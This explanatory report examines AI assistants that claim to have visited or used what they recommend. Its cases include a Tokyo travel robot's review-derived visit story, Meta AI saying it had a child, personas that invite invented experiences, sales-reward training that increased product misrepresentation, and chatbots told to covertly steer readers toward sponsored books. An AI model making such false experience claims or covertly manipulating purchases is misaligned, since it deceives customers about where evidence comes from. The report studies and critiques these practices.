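# AI Assistants That Claim Personal Experience When Recommending Places and Products

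## What an experience claim is, and a travel robot that made one

An experience claim is a first-person statement that the speaker has visited, used, tasted or felt something, such as "I stayed there in May and slept well." People make such claims when they recommend hotels, restaurants or shoes, and listeners normally count them as evidence because the speaker has experience that they lack.

AI assistants now recommend places and products too, and some of them also claim personal experience. They run on language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. A language model has never slept in a hotel, so when it describes its own stay, it has either made the stay up or pieced it together from real guests' accounts. It makes such claims because of its training and instructions.

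An early example is Shoko, a robot that played a travel agent in Tokyo in August 2022. LINE, the Japanese messaging company, entered it in that year's Dialogue Robot Competition. *Tourist Guidance Robot Based on HyperCLOVA* (Yamazaki, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built. HyperCLOVA is a Japanese language model with 82 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

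### Five minutes at a travel counter

Every team in the contest used the same android and supplied its conversation. *Overview of Dialogue Robot Competition 2022* (Minato, Higashinaka and colleagues, 2022) describes the android as about 165 centimetres tall and feminine in appearance, with immobile arms and soft silicone skin on its face and hands. The organisers set up a mock travel agency in a Tokyo science museum, with uniforms and logos from real agencies, and invited visitors aged twelve or over to sit down as customers.

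A customer picked two sights from a list of six, which included Madame Tussauds Tokyo and the Tokyo Trick Art Museum. The customer then talked with the robot in Japanese for about five minutes to settle on one of the two. The organisers had picked one of the pair at random for the robot to recommend, and customers did not learn which one it was.

LINE wrote a fixed scenario and let HyperCLOVA fill in much of the wording. The model's prompt for each step was a written instruction followed by a few worked examples. Shoko bowed, greeted the customer and asked what they did for a living, partly to relax them and partly to show that it could handle full sentences. It described the two sights in a line each. It then asked who was coming along, whether they had a car, and some yes-or-no questions that HyperCLOVA had drawn from the description of the sight, such as whether the customer liked detective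 dramas. Shoko also asked what mattered most to the customer when travelling. The system didn't use the answer, but LINE's team kept the question because people like to feel that someone is listening.

The recommendation opened with a set phrase, "according to your information, we recommend", followed by the name of the sight that the organisers had drawn. Shoko gave reasons, then argued against the other sight. In one example, it criticised the Water Science Museum for having few reviews. The customer could then ask questions, which HyperCLOVA answered using a database of opening hours, prices, customer reviews and review scores that the team had taken from two travel websites, Jalan and TripAdvisor. In the prompt's worked example, Shoko begins an answer with "According to the search information" and quotes a ticket price for Tokyo Tower.

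In the closing phase, Shoko told the customer that time was nearly up and tried once more to persuade them. In this attempt, Yamazaki and colleagues write, the robot "talks about the experience of visiting the recommended tourist sight". HyperCLOVA wrote this story too, and the team put positive TripAdvisor reviews into its prompt "to generate a plausible experience". That phrase most naturally means an experience of Shoko's own, since a summary of other people's visits would not need to be plausible.

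The prompt contained real visitors' accounts, but the output described a visit by the robot. Shoko's model answer named the source of a ticket price, whereas LINE's account of the closing mentions no such credit for the visit. Unfavourable opinions were also left out, so the story could not reflect the view of anyone who had found the museum dull.

### Trust and persuasion scores

The organisers measured persuasion on a hundred-step scale that ran from one sight to the other. Each customer marked their leaning on it before and after the talk. The recommendation effect is how far the mark moved towards the sight the robot recommended, so a move of 20 steps towards the other sight scored −20. A team's score was the average over its customers. Customers also answered nine questions about their impressions on a seven-point scale, including whether they had trusted the robot.

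In the preliminary round, 347 customers tried the robots of twelve teams and the organisers' baseline system, or about 27 customers for each. LINE's Shoko had the highest trust score, 5.19 out of 7. Its recommendation effect was 29.27, compared with 5.38 for the baseline and 45.88 for the leading team, MIYAMA. Minato and colleagues report that the top three teams scored clearly higher than the rest on this measure, and that most of their customers' preferences shifted towards the recommended sight.

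These numbers can't show that a good travel story persuades people to visit a museum, because nobody tested the closing story separately. The baseline made no small talk, used no information from the web, ignored the customer's tastes and replied "I don't know" when its data didn't contain an answer, so Shoko differed from it in many ways. To measure the story's effect, LINE would have had to run the same robot with the story for some customers and without it for others. The next year's contest didn't answer the question either, because the task had changed to planning a day in Kyoto with two stops, according to *Overview of Dialogue Robot Competition 2023* (2024).

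Shoko's developers, Yamazaki and colleagues, guessed that the robot earned its trust score because its flexible replies made customers feel heard. The organisers, Minato and colleagues, guessed that the reason was its correct answers to a wide range of questions. Neither guess involved the story. The leading team got its larger effect with a different method. *Personality-adapted multimodal dialogue system* (Miyama and Okada, 2022) describes a robot that estimated the customer's personality from their face, paid them a compliment based on the result, and then made three selling points for the sight in a louder voice. Miyama and Okada suspect that the thorough sales pitch produced most of the effect.

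*Spoken Dialogue Strategy Focusing on Asymmetric Communication with Android Robots* (Kawakubo, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) reports that its team, DSML-TDU, had a mean recommendation effect of 11.5 over 29 customers, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single customer's score from the mean) of 26.2. That makes the team's average uncertain by about ten points in either direction. If LINE's customers varied as much, its 24-point lead over the baseline is too large to attribute to chance. The trust ranking is much less certain. DSML-TDU's trust scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, which makes the average uncertain by about 0.7, and LINE beat the next team on trust by only 0.15. All of DSML-TDU's customers came on one day, a holiday, and scores fell later that day, when the hall was noisy.

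LINE won the final in October 2022, but the win is not evidence of persuasiveness, because the judges did not score the recommendation effect. According to the Dialogue Robot Competition's *Results* page, five judges, four from the organising committee and one with travel-counter experience, marked the finalists on informativeness, naturalness, likeability, satisfaction and technical quality.

### What the rivals let their robots say

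Other teams made different choices about what a robot may say about the world and about itself. Team CIS, from Doshisha University, wrote every line by hand because a language model might describe exhibits or products that do not exist. Yoshimaru, Masuda and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Dialogue Robot System to Improve Credibility in Sightseeing Spot Recommendations* that such false information "may cause ethical and legal problems". Their robot still scored below average on trust, and they suspect that its many questions felt like an interrogation.

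Writing every line by hand prevents a model from inventing experiences, but the writers can still invent them. Team irisapu, from Aichi Prefectural University, had its robot say, "Actually, this is my first day on the job". In *Hospitable Travel Agent Dialogue Robot*, Tsubokura, Kishi and colleagues (2022) explain that a customer who thinks the clerk is new will mind a clumsy answer less. The same robot replied "Me too!" when a customer said they were an indoor person.

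*Team OS's System for Dialogue Robot Competition 2022* (Kubo, Yanagimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that asks what the customer usually eats when out and then says it likes eating that too. The program fills a blank in the scripted line with whatever food the customer has just named, so a customer who says noodles is told that the robot likes noodles.

| Team | Feature of the robot's talk | Trust (of 7) | Recommendation effect |
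|---|---|---|---|
| MIYAMA | Personality reading, three selling points | 4.92 | 45.88 |
| LINE | Closing story of a visit, drawn from reviews | 5.19 | 29.27 |
| OS | Hand-written tastes and memories | 5.04 | 18.12 |
| CIS | Hand-written lines only, to avoid false information | 4.04 | 13.44 |
| irisapu | Hand-written "first day on the job" | 4.56 | 11.29 |
| Baseline | Facts about the sights, no small talk | 4.30 | 5.38 |

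The two robots with the highest trust scores both talked about experiences or tastes they could not have had. There were only six systems, and they differed in many other ways, so this is only a reason to run a proper experiment.

### Operator, persona and three kinds of statement

The first day at work is part of a persona, the name, character and life story that an assistant is told to present. Shoko's persona was a tourist guide, described in one of LINE's prompts as someone "who is always cheerful". A persona can be little more than a change of voice. Kawakubo and colleagues' robot told customers it would now take on a character tailored to them, then switched from a stiff low voice to a soft high one for everybody.

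The operator, the business that deploys an assistant and writes its instructions, usually writes the persona too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word "operator" in much the same sense, to distinguish those who build on its models from end users. In the contest, each team was its own operator. At a real counter, the operator would be the travel agency, perhaps using a model rented from another company. An experience claim may come from the operator or the model. LINE's closing story was deliberate, since LINE had planned a visit story and supplied the material for it.

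A customer learns nothing about the museum from the persona's name, its cheerful manner, or its false claim to be on its first day at work. The persona becomes relevant to the customer's decision when its life story includes the place or product being recommended. The resulting statements differ in what they are based on. Suppose that several visitors to the Tokyo Trick Art Museum have written in reviews that the paintings made them laugh.

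An invented claim is an experience claim with no real person's experience behind it. An assistant that has seen no reviews makes one if it says, "I went to the Trick Art Museum last week, and the paintings made me laugh." Dialogue systems have done this for years. *Design guidelines for developing systems for dialogue system competitions* (Komatani, Takeda and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat program that played the user's old school friend in a 2019 contest. It said it had taken a trip to Okinawa, or to Hokkaido if the user had already talked about Okinawa. The judges were rating how human it seemed, so the made-up trip was part of the task. LINE's later chatbot, a virtual character named Yotsuba, produced its trip with a language model. In a sample conversation in *An Open-Domain Avatar Chatbot by Exploiting a Large Language Model* (Yamazaki, Mizumoto and colleagues, 2023), a user asks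 whether Yotsuba likes travelling, and the reply begins "I recently went to Kyoto!" The system also stores what it has said about itself and can put it into later prompts, so a trip the model made up once may stay in the character's life story.

A review-derived claim is an experience claim built from customers' reviews but told as the assistant's own. If the assistant has visitors' reviews in its prompt and says, "When I went to the Trick Art Museum, the paintings made me laugh," it is presenting a visitor's experience as its own. Shoko's closing story is a claim of this kind, but a model that has reviews in its prompt can still add details that no reviewer wrote, so a single story can mix review-derived and invented claims. In *Building a hospitable and reliable dialogue system for android robots*, Yamazaki, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) list hallucinations, which are fluent but unfounded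 statements by a model, among the problems they met with Shoko.

An attributed report passes on customers' experiences and says that they are the customers'. "Several people who reviewed the Trick Art Museum wrote that the paintings made them laugh" is an attributed report, not an experience claim, because the assistant doesn't claim to have visited the museum. It can still mislead, for example if the operator has held back the bad reviews, as LINE did for its closing story. But the customer knows that the reaction came from reviewers and could, in principle, look up the reviews.

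An invented claim and one derived from reviews can sound identical to a customer, so only someone who can see the prompt and the reviews can tell them apart. A customer can recognise an attributed report on hearing it. Having Shoko give attributed reports would have taken little extra work, because the reviews were already in the prompt and the instruction could have asked for what visitors had written.

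## How a language model comes to claim an experience

Shoko told its visit story because LINE asked for one and supplied the reviews. A language model can make the same kind of claim without such a plan. It can learn to do so from the human text it was trained on, or an operator can give it a persona with a past. It can also repeat what reviewers wrote without saying that the experience was theirs. Finally, training that rewards a model for persuading customers can favour persuasive sentences whether or not they are true. These four routes overlap in practice, but each starts from a different input, and a developer or operator has to block each one in a different place.

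### Imitation of human text

A language model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. At each step, training raises the probability that the model gives to the word the writer chose. On a travel forum, somebody who asks whether a hotel is any good often gets an answer that begins "I stayed there", since most people who reply have stayed there. The model learns that those words tend to follow that question. Training doesn't penalize the model for never having been to the hotel, so it produces the same sentence.

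*Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) measured how much of this human text a machine could not honestly repeat. The study used 880 short two-turn dialogues from nine sources, most of which developers used to train chatbots. Crowdworkers imagined that a machine had spoken the second turn. Some pictured a humanoid robot, and others a chatbot from the year 2027. They rated on a five-point scale whether the machine could "truthfully say" the line, and a line counted as possible if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3.

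| Source | What it contains | Lines impossible for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat personas | Single sentences describing invented people | About half |
| Blender and Blender 2 | Replies written by two chatbots | About a third |
| Multi-Session Chat | Crowdworkers getting to know each other | About 30% |
| Reddit | Posts from 100 busy forums | About 20% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Chat based on encyclopedia articles | About 14% |
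| Empathetic Dialogues, Persuasion for Good | Sympathetic listening, appeals for donations | About 10% |
| MultiWOZ | Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |

MultiWOZ probably contained so few claims of personal experience because a booking clerk can tell a customer that a table is free without mentioning their own past. Blender's results are more worrying. Its training mix resembled Reddit, personal chat, Wikipedia chat and sympathetic listening, and its replies claimed personal experience about as often as the chattiest of those sources. Each source was judged on roughly a hundred lines, so small differences between them mean little.

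Raters also applied "impossible" to more than experience claims. They objected to machines that claimed to have feelings or preferences, and in 80 of the 215 explanations that Gros and colleagues sorted, the rater gave no clear reason. The figures are best read as an upper limit on how often these sources contain claims to have been somewhere or used something.

Gros and colleagues then tried to build a filter that would catch impossible lines before a user saw them. Their best classifiers reached an ROC-AUC of about 0.8. This is the chance that a classifier rates a random impossible line as more likely to be impossible than a random possible one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Out of 100 test lines, about 19 would be impossible. One of the best classifiers, DeBERTa v3 Base, would catch 16 of those but also block 23 possible lines. That makes about 26 errors, compared with 19 if every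 line were let through. Gros and colleagues judged such scores too low for a real product, though noisy ratings were part of the reason they were low.

They also tried telling GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, that it was an AI assistant. When they tested it on 40 deliberately awkward user messages, about 17% of the largest version's replies were still impossible for an AI, and much smaller models did no better or worse.

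That was in 2022, and developers now put a model through a further stage of training, in which they reward the kinds of reply they want. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants trained this way with a benchmark called AnthroBench. A model playing a user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large). The researchers looked for 14 human-like behaviours in the replies. Two of these come close to experience claims: claiming a personal history, such as childhood memories or life events, and claiming to see, taste or touch. In two of the eight scenarios, planning a trip and choosing a birthday present, a person might want a recommendation.

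All four assistants behaved much alike. Using "I" and affirming the user's feelings were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every assistant's messages. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers train their models to be friendly but to avoid talk of family or childhood. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, not in those about planning. Still, in one sample reply, an assistant claims personal experience, telling a user who gets anxious at parties that deep breaths have helped it and that it steps outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming.

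For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test with a single question misses many of them. This doesn't show that long conversations encourage such claims, because an even spread over five turns would put 80% of first appearances after the opening reply. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that one human-like reply made another more likely in the next turn, especially for claims about inner states or a body. That fits how the models work, because everything said so far is part of the input for the next reply. An assistant that has mentioned its trip in May may therefore keep later replies consistent with that claim. Some topics may also keep inviting such replies.

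Developers have since replaced those four models. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies 13 of AnthroBench's definitions, including personal history, to new conversations in which users reveal things about themselves. These conversations are quite different from requests for shopping advice, and neither benchmark has a separate category for assistants claiming to have used what they recommend. How often current assistants make such claims without a persona or an instruction to do so is still unknown.

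A public failure in 2024 showed how much the setting matters. That April, 404 Media and the Associated Press reported on Meta AI, the assistant Meta had built into Facebook. A parent in a New York group had asked whether anyone had experience with the city's programmes for gifted children who also have a disability. The assistant replied that it had such a child. When members objected, it apologised and said it was a language model with no experiences or children. In another group, where neighbours give things away, it offered items that did not exist.

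Meta did not publish an account of what went wrong in the model, but the most likely cause is imitation. In a parents' group, a reply to "does anyone have experience with this?" would most likely come from a parent. Meta had also set the assistant to answer posts that nobody else had answered within an hour, so it responded to questions meant for people with personal experience.

A developer can counter imitation in the training data. Gros and colleagues recommend telling the people who write or rate training dialogues that the speaker is a machine, because a rater who pictures a human will approve of a human answer. Filters have probably improved too. For most of the behaviours in AnthroBench, human raters also flagged more than 85% of the replies that the judging models flagged, compared with 41% for the 2022 filter, though the two tasks differ. An operator can also keep its assistant out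 of threads where people ask one another about their own experiences, which Meta did not do.

### A persona with a past

The model receives the operator's instructions before the customer's first message, and it answers as the character they describe would. Suppose an operator writes that the assistant is Maya, a travel writer who has spent ten years on the road, and a customer asks Maya whether she has been to Lisbon. A travel writer with that career probably has, so the most fitting answer is yes, perhaps with invented details such as a tram ride or a custard tart, even though the operator never mentioned Lisbon. A two-line biography can lead the model to invent a claim about every place a customer asks about, and the operator will not have reviewed any of these claims.

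The PersonaChat result suggests that this happens easily. Each persona has three to five sentences, and raters thought about half of the sentences were impossible for a machine. If each sentence independently had a 50% chance of being impossible, a machine could truthfully say every sentence in only one of sixteen four-sentence personas.

Giving a model a human biography also makes it less open about being an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports an experiment on sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave each model professional personas with human work experience, asked about its knowledge and expertise, and recorded whether it acknowledged being an AI. Across 19,200 responses, some models that readily acknowledged this under neutral instructions did so far less often under a persona. Models of similar size differed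 a lot, so operators can't assume that a larger model will be more candid and have to test their own model and persona together.

A model that doesn't mention being an AI has not yet claimed an experience. But if it is asked about its expertise and answers without mentioning training or data, it has little to use except the life story in its prompt.

Instructions can also reduce such claims. For an experiment with 1,101 people, Ibrahim and colleagues prepared two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro that differed only in their instructions, with one prompt calling for frequent human-like behaviour and the other for very little. On AnthroBench, the first version showed more of it than the ordinary model in every category, including claims to be a person and to have a body, and the second showed less. An operator can therefore keep Maya's name and cheerfulness but delete the ten years on the road, or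 add a line specifying what the model should reply when a customer asks whether it has been somewhere.

That remedy works only if the operator wants to use it. If the operator likes the claims, the remaining barrier is the model's training. Some developers publish rules on what a persona may say.

### Reviews retold with the speaker changed

A guest's honest review is a true experience claim. When an assistant repeats the review word for word as its own, the claim becomes false because "I" now refers to the assistant.

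The model usually changes the wording as well. Suppose a model has two hotel reviews in its prompt. One guest spent two nights there in May, had a quiet room over the courtyard and complained that breakfast ended too early. Another came in August with children who loved the pool. The operator asks for a warm account of a stay, and the model writes: "When I stayed there in May, my room over the courtyard was so quiet that I overslept and nearly missed breakfast. Luckily there was still time for the pool."

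The courtyard, the quiet, the breakfast and the pool all come from the reviews, but the model added the oversleeping. It did so because a story needs one narrator and a reason for one event to follow another, and the reviews contained only scattered facts. The model also merged two holidays into one that nobody took, and turned a complaint about breakfast into a compliment to the bedroom.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) gives an idea of how much personal detail a model will fill in. In the summer of 2025 Renze, a professional author, used OpenAI's models to draft a gift book of 366 daily entries about her own life, each built around a first-person anecdote. The models received a template, two sample days containing personal facts, and a quotation for each day. A year later an AI auditor compared every anecdote with her memoirs, published writing and talk transcripts.

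| What the auditor found | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The record confirms the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| The setting or person is real, but the scene has no support | 227 | 62.0% |
| Nothing in the record relates to the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| The record contradicts the scene | 19 | 5.2% |

The auditor therefore could not corroborate 354 of the 366 anecdotes. Some of these may still be true, because people don't write down everything that happens to them. Only the anecdotes for the 19 contradicted days are demonstrably false. Recurring false themes included children Renze does not have and a career as an ocean sailor.

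The largest group, which is the most relevant to reviews, shows a pattern Renze calls "grounded drift". For example, she did work at the software company Evernote, but one entry has her working 80-hour weeks there, a figure that appears nowhere in her records. The sample days had given the models a few real names and places, and the template required a new anecdote every day. The models didn't have 366 real episodes to draw on, so they placed plausible scenes in the real settings. The 12 confirmed scenes came mostly from her public career or from stories she had told in public for years.

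These records come from one person, and the auditor was a language model. Two other AI raters each checked a sample of 60 days. They agreed with the auditor on whether a scene had support in 95% and 98% of cases, but their estimates of the share of drift ranged from 43% to 82%. The overall failure rate is therefore much more reliable than the split between kinds of failure, although AI raters could all make the same mistakes.

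Renze also repeated the exercise on 60 days with two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Given the original inputs, neither produced a scene that the raters could corroborate, which was almost inevitable because neither had seen her records. In another test, GPT-5.4 received relevant excerpts from her writing, along with instructions to use only corroborated material and to say when it didn't know. The raters still confirmed only 10 of the 60 scenes, though they may have missed a few because they also worked from excerpts.

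The 97% failure rate doesn't estimate how often shopping assistants fail, because Renze asked for first-person stories about a human life. A good set of hotel reviews may also suit the task of recommending a hotel better than a few excerpts suit a quotation of the day. However, Shoko's instructions were looser than GPT-5.4's in that last test, since LINE asked only for a plausible experience, not a corroborated one.

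The easiest remedy is still to instruct the model to attribute what it reports, and some methods keep each review's source attached. Renze's remedy also helps. Where an entry had no confirmed anecdote, she planned to keep its lesson and cut the scene. A hotel assistant can likewise report that guests praise the quiet rooms without claiming to have stayed there. Checking the text after the model has written it is harder to get right, because the check has to cover who is speaking as well as whether the content matches the reviews. A check of content alone would pass "my room was quiet", because some guest did have a quiet room.

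### Training that rewards acceptance or sales

Training on customers' reactions can make an occasional false claim more common. The model writes several pitches, a customer or a stand-in for one picks the most attractive, and training makes similar pitches more likely. If customers prefer pitches in which the model says it visited the place, it will make that claim more often, even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

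Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep such a system honest. Their film recommender, P4LM, learned from four rewards:

- Precision is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the film's description implies what the pitch says.
- Appeal measures how convincing the pitch is. Google's PaLM 2 model compared pairs of pitches and named the more convincing one, and the researchers fitted a scoring model to those choices.
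- Personalisation measures how well the pitch suits the particular user.
- Preference relevance measures how closely the pitch matches a written list of the user's tastes.

The appeal scores follow a standard rule for paired contests. If two pitches score *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so a lead of one point means winning about 73% of the time. The total reward was

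2.0 × precision + 0.1 × appeal + 1.0 × personalisation + 1.0 × preference relevance,

minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The scores run on different scales, so the weights alone don't show how much each one counted.

The recommender's precision was 0.54 before this training and 0.71 after training with all four rewards. When Jeong and colleagues rewarded appeal alone, precision was 0.52, within the margin of error of the starting value. That reward did not clearly make the pitches less faithful, but it gave the model no incentive to make them more faithful. Rewarding personalisation alone lowered precision to 0.47.

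Human raters, however, gave their highest marks for precision to the model trained only on appeal, and their lowest to the one trained only on precision. Jeong and colleagues suspect that the precision-only model had learned to exploit the classifier. It's also possible that a persuasive pitch seems more accurate to people, in which case customers would be poor judges of the claims that persuade them.

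Precision here means agreement with the source, which can be wrong. PaLM 2 wrote the film descriptions, and it mistakenly described the boy hero's protector in *Terminator 2* as a human soldier instead of a reprogrammed cyborg. P4LM repeated the mistake and still scored well on precision, while the version without reward training described the cyborg correctly.

None of the example pitches for *Frozen*, *Terminator 2* and *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* claims that the assistant has seen the film. The precision reward would probably discourage such a claim, since a plot summary does not imply that the assistant saw the film. That protection would be weaker if an item's description included users' reviews, which Jeong and colleagues allow. If a reviewer wrote "I saw it twice", a classifier that compares only the description and the pitch would count the same sentence in the pitch as supported.

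P4LM was designed to be accurate, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when a model learns from sales alone. They had two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write one-paragraph pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, and told them to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, read two pitches and chose which product to buy. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning pitches, and a second also taught them to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentation.

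| Model | Training | Win rate against untrained version | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.93% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.08% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.52% | 1.27% |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The untrained model's score varied from 1.76% to 2.54% over three runs of the check. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose more in relative terms, from about nine pitches to fifteen, while its sales hardly changed.

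The main reason to think the effect is real is its consistency. El and Zou repeated all their tests with customers described by age, income and education instead of by life stories. Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences, including one rise from 2.44% to 3.58%. The comparisons are not independent because they share untrained models, but the direction is hard to dismiss. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

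El and Zou show that training a model on sales can increase its false statements about a product, but they did not test whether it also produces claims of personal experience. In their example, the untrained model's pitch for a protective Garmin watch case does not mention the material. After training on pitches and comments, the model advertises "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description never mentions silicone. El and Zou checked pitches only for unfair or deceptive trade practices and did not count claims of personal use separately. It is reasonable to guess that the training would also produce "I wear mine every day", since the same selection would favour that sentence if customers liked it.

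The model was told throughout to stay true to the description, but this did not prevent the increase. It is better to intervene in the reward, either by discarding winning pitches that make unsupported claims before the model learns from them or by penalizing such claims. El and Zou suggest running such checks during training, but little forces a company to do so. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI rejected the election version of the task as unsafe but accepted the sales version. The resulting model's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 58% of the time.

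## Whether experience claims change what customers choose

Training on sales will teach an assistant to say "I stayed there and loved it" only if that sentence makes customers more likely to buy. This is hard to test because three effects usually occur together.

If an assistant recommends a hotel in Lisbon and bookings rise, three things may have contributed: the recommendation itself, which listed the hotel first and gave a reason to choose it; the assistant's human-like manner, such as a name, a warm tone or a face; and its claim to have slept there. To measure the effect of the recommendation, researchers compare customers who receive it with customers who don't. To measure the effect of manner, they keep the recommendation and change the voice or face. To measure the effect of the claimed experience, they change only the sentence about the stay. Shoko, the travel robot in Tokyo, used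 all three at the counter, so its persuasion score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Why a seller would want the claim

A customer can check a laptop's memory before buying it but can't tell whether a restaurant's fish is good before eating there, so people ask someone who has eaten it. An assistant can supply the price and opening hours, but customers may well suspect that it has nothing useful to say about the taste.

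Consistent with this suspicion, Longoni and Cian (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* that people preferred an AI's recommendation when they cared about practical qualities and a human's when they cared about pleasure. Longoni and Cian call this the word-of-machine effect. They ran ten experiments with more than 3,000 people, according to a release on Newswire. In one, 76% of participants chose a human estate agent's suggestion over an AI's when judging how much fun a home would be, according to the Darden School of Business, where Cian teaches.

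The source of a recommendation can even affect how people rate a product's taste. Lloyd Melnick's *Word-of-machine effect with recommendation engines* (2020) recounts an experiment in which 144 people tried two chocolate cakes. An AI had supposedly selected the ingredients for one, and a human chocolatier had supposedly selected them for the other. The cakes were identical, but the tasters rated the AI's cake as healthier and less tasty.

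The preference has limits. Longoni and Cian found that people with practical goals turned away from the AI when the recommendation had to match their own unusual preferences. The whole effect disappeared when the AI assisted a human adviser instead of replacing one. *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* (Longoni and Cian, 2020) reports that such a pair did as well as a human alone. A travel company can therefore overcome the resistance honestly by having an employee who knows the hotels choose among the assistant's suggestions, and by telling customers so.

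*Influence of human versus AI recommenders* reports the same split in three further experiments, where human recommenders had more influence than AI for products bought for pleasure but not for practical ones. The proposed reason is that people think more about what is going on in a human recommender's mind. If that is right, a story about visiting a place might help an assistant influence customers by giving them a mind to imagine, but the experiments didn't test such stories.

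Not every study finds a human advantage. In *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions to Products*, Mazzù, Andria and colleagues (2025) showed 485 people in the United States and Britain a shop page for either a laptop, most of whose qualities buyers can judge from its specifications, or a virtual reality headset, which they have to try. The page credited the recommendation to either an AI or a set of industry experts. People were slightly more willing to follow the AI (4.44 on a seven-point scale) than the experts (4.19). The AI had an advantage for the laptop, but the two sources did about equally well for the headset.

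That result is weaker than it looks. Mazzù and colleagues report p-values of 0.008 or 0.009 for the overall differences between AI and experts, but the test statistics printed beside them correspond to p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. Their next experiment, with 247 people, is more relevant to experience claims. It described the human as a "Super Expert" with long experience, a high reputation and strong qualifications, and people preferred this person's advice on the headset, which they had not done with an ordinary expert. Because that description combined experience with reputation and qualifications, any of the three could have made the difference. A third experiment, with 293 people, casts some doubt on combining human and AI advice, because a Super Expert combined with an AI did worse for the laptop than either alone.

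All this research varies who gives the advice, not whether the adviser claims to have tried the product. It does explain why such a claim is tempting, since a machine starts at a disadvantage when people are buying something for pleasure, and claiming a visit would supply the experience it seems to lack. It also suggests that the claim could fail, because customers who doubt that a machine can judge a meal may not believe it when it claims to have tried one.

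### Selling without a story

Chatbots can sell very effectively without claiming to have visited a place. The best evidence comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and picked one to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

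The software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the rest, and someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% |
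| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 403 | 40.7% |

The 4.4-point gap between the search page and the chat (the top two rows) could be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34 points, with no significant difference among the five models. Labelling the sponsored books lowered the figure only slightly, to 55.5%.

This experiment isolates the effect of a persuasive recommendation. To see how the chatbots persuaded readers, Salvi and colleagues sorted their language into eleven tactics. The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes, cited their popularity, and made plausible claims about their reception that the catalogue didn't support. Outright falsehoods, such as an invented award, were only three percentage points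 more common for sponsored books than for the others.

None of the eleven tactics is a claim to have read the book. If a chatbot wrote "I couldn't put it down", the coders would probably have classified it as emotional language, so we can't learn from the experiment how often the models made such claims or whether the claims helped.

Readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This tactic had the strongest link with success, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, and readers who were easy to persuade may also have led the models to use more of these tactics. Superlatives were so common that their effect was impossible to estimate.

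The chatbots changed which book people chose but did not make them value it more. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The differences between groups were not significant, although the researchers had predicted that chatting would raise the share. They read this as a sign of real conviction, since people kept books that a chatbot had pushed on them about as often as books they had found themselves. The result also gives no evidence that a chatbot would increase total sales. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and hardly at all in the search group.

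The experiment offers only a hint about whether facts or stories persuade better. The chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books and scored lower on a measure of analytical language. Salvi and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which evidence and analysis were the most prominent means of persuasion. Arguing about politics may simply call for different language than recommending a novel. A claimed experience would also be hard to classify as fact or story, because "I stayed there and the room was quiet" is both a small story and a piece of evidence.

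### The effect of a human-like manner

In *AI-Generated Recommendations*, Baek, Kim and Kim (2025) asked 119 American adults to imagine planning a Caribbean cruise and showed them screenshots of ChatGPT's advice. One version used plain language and the other used figures of speech. The figurative version made people more eager to visit, apparently because they pictured the place more vividly.

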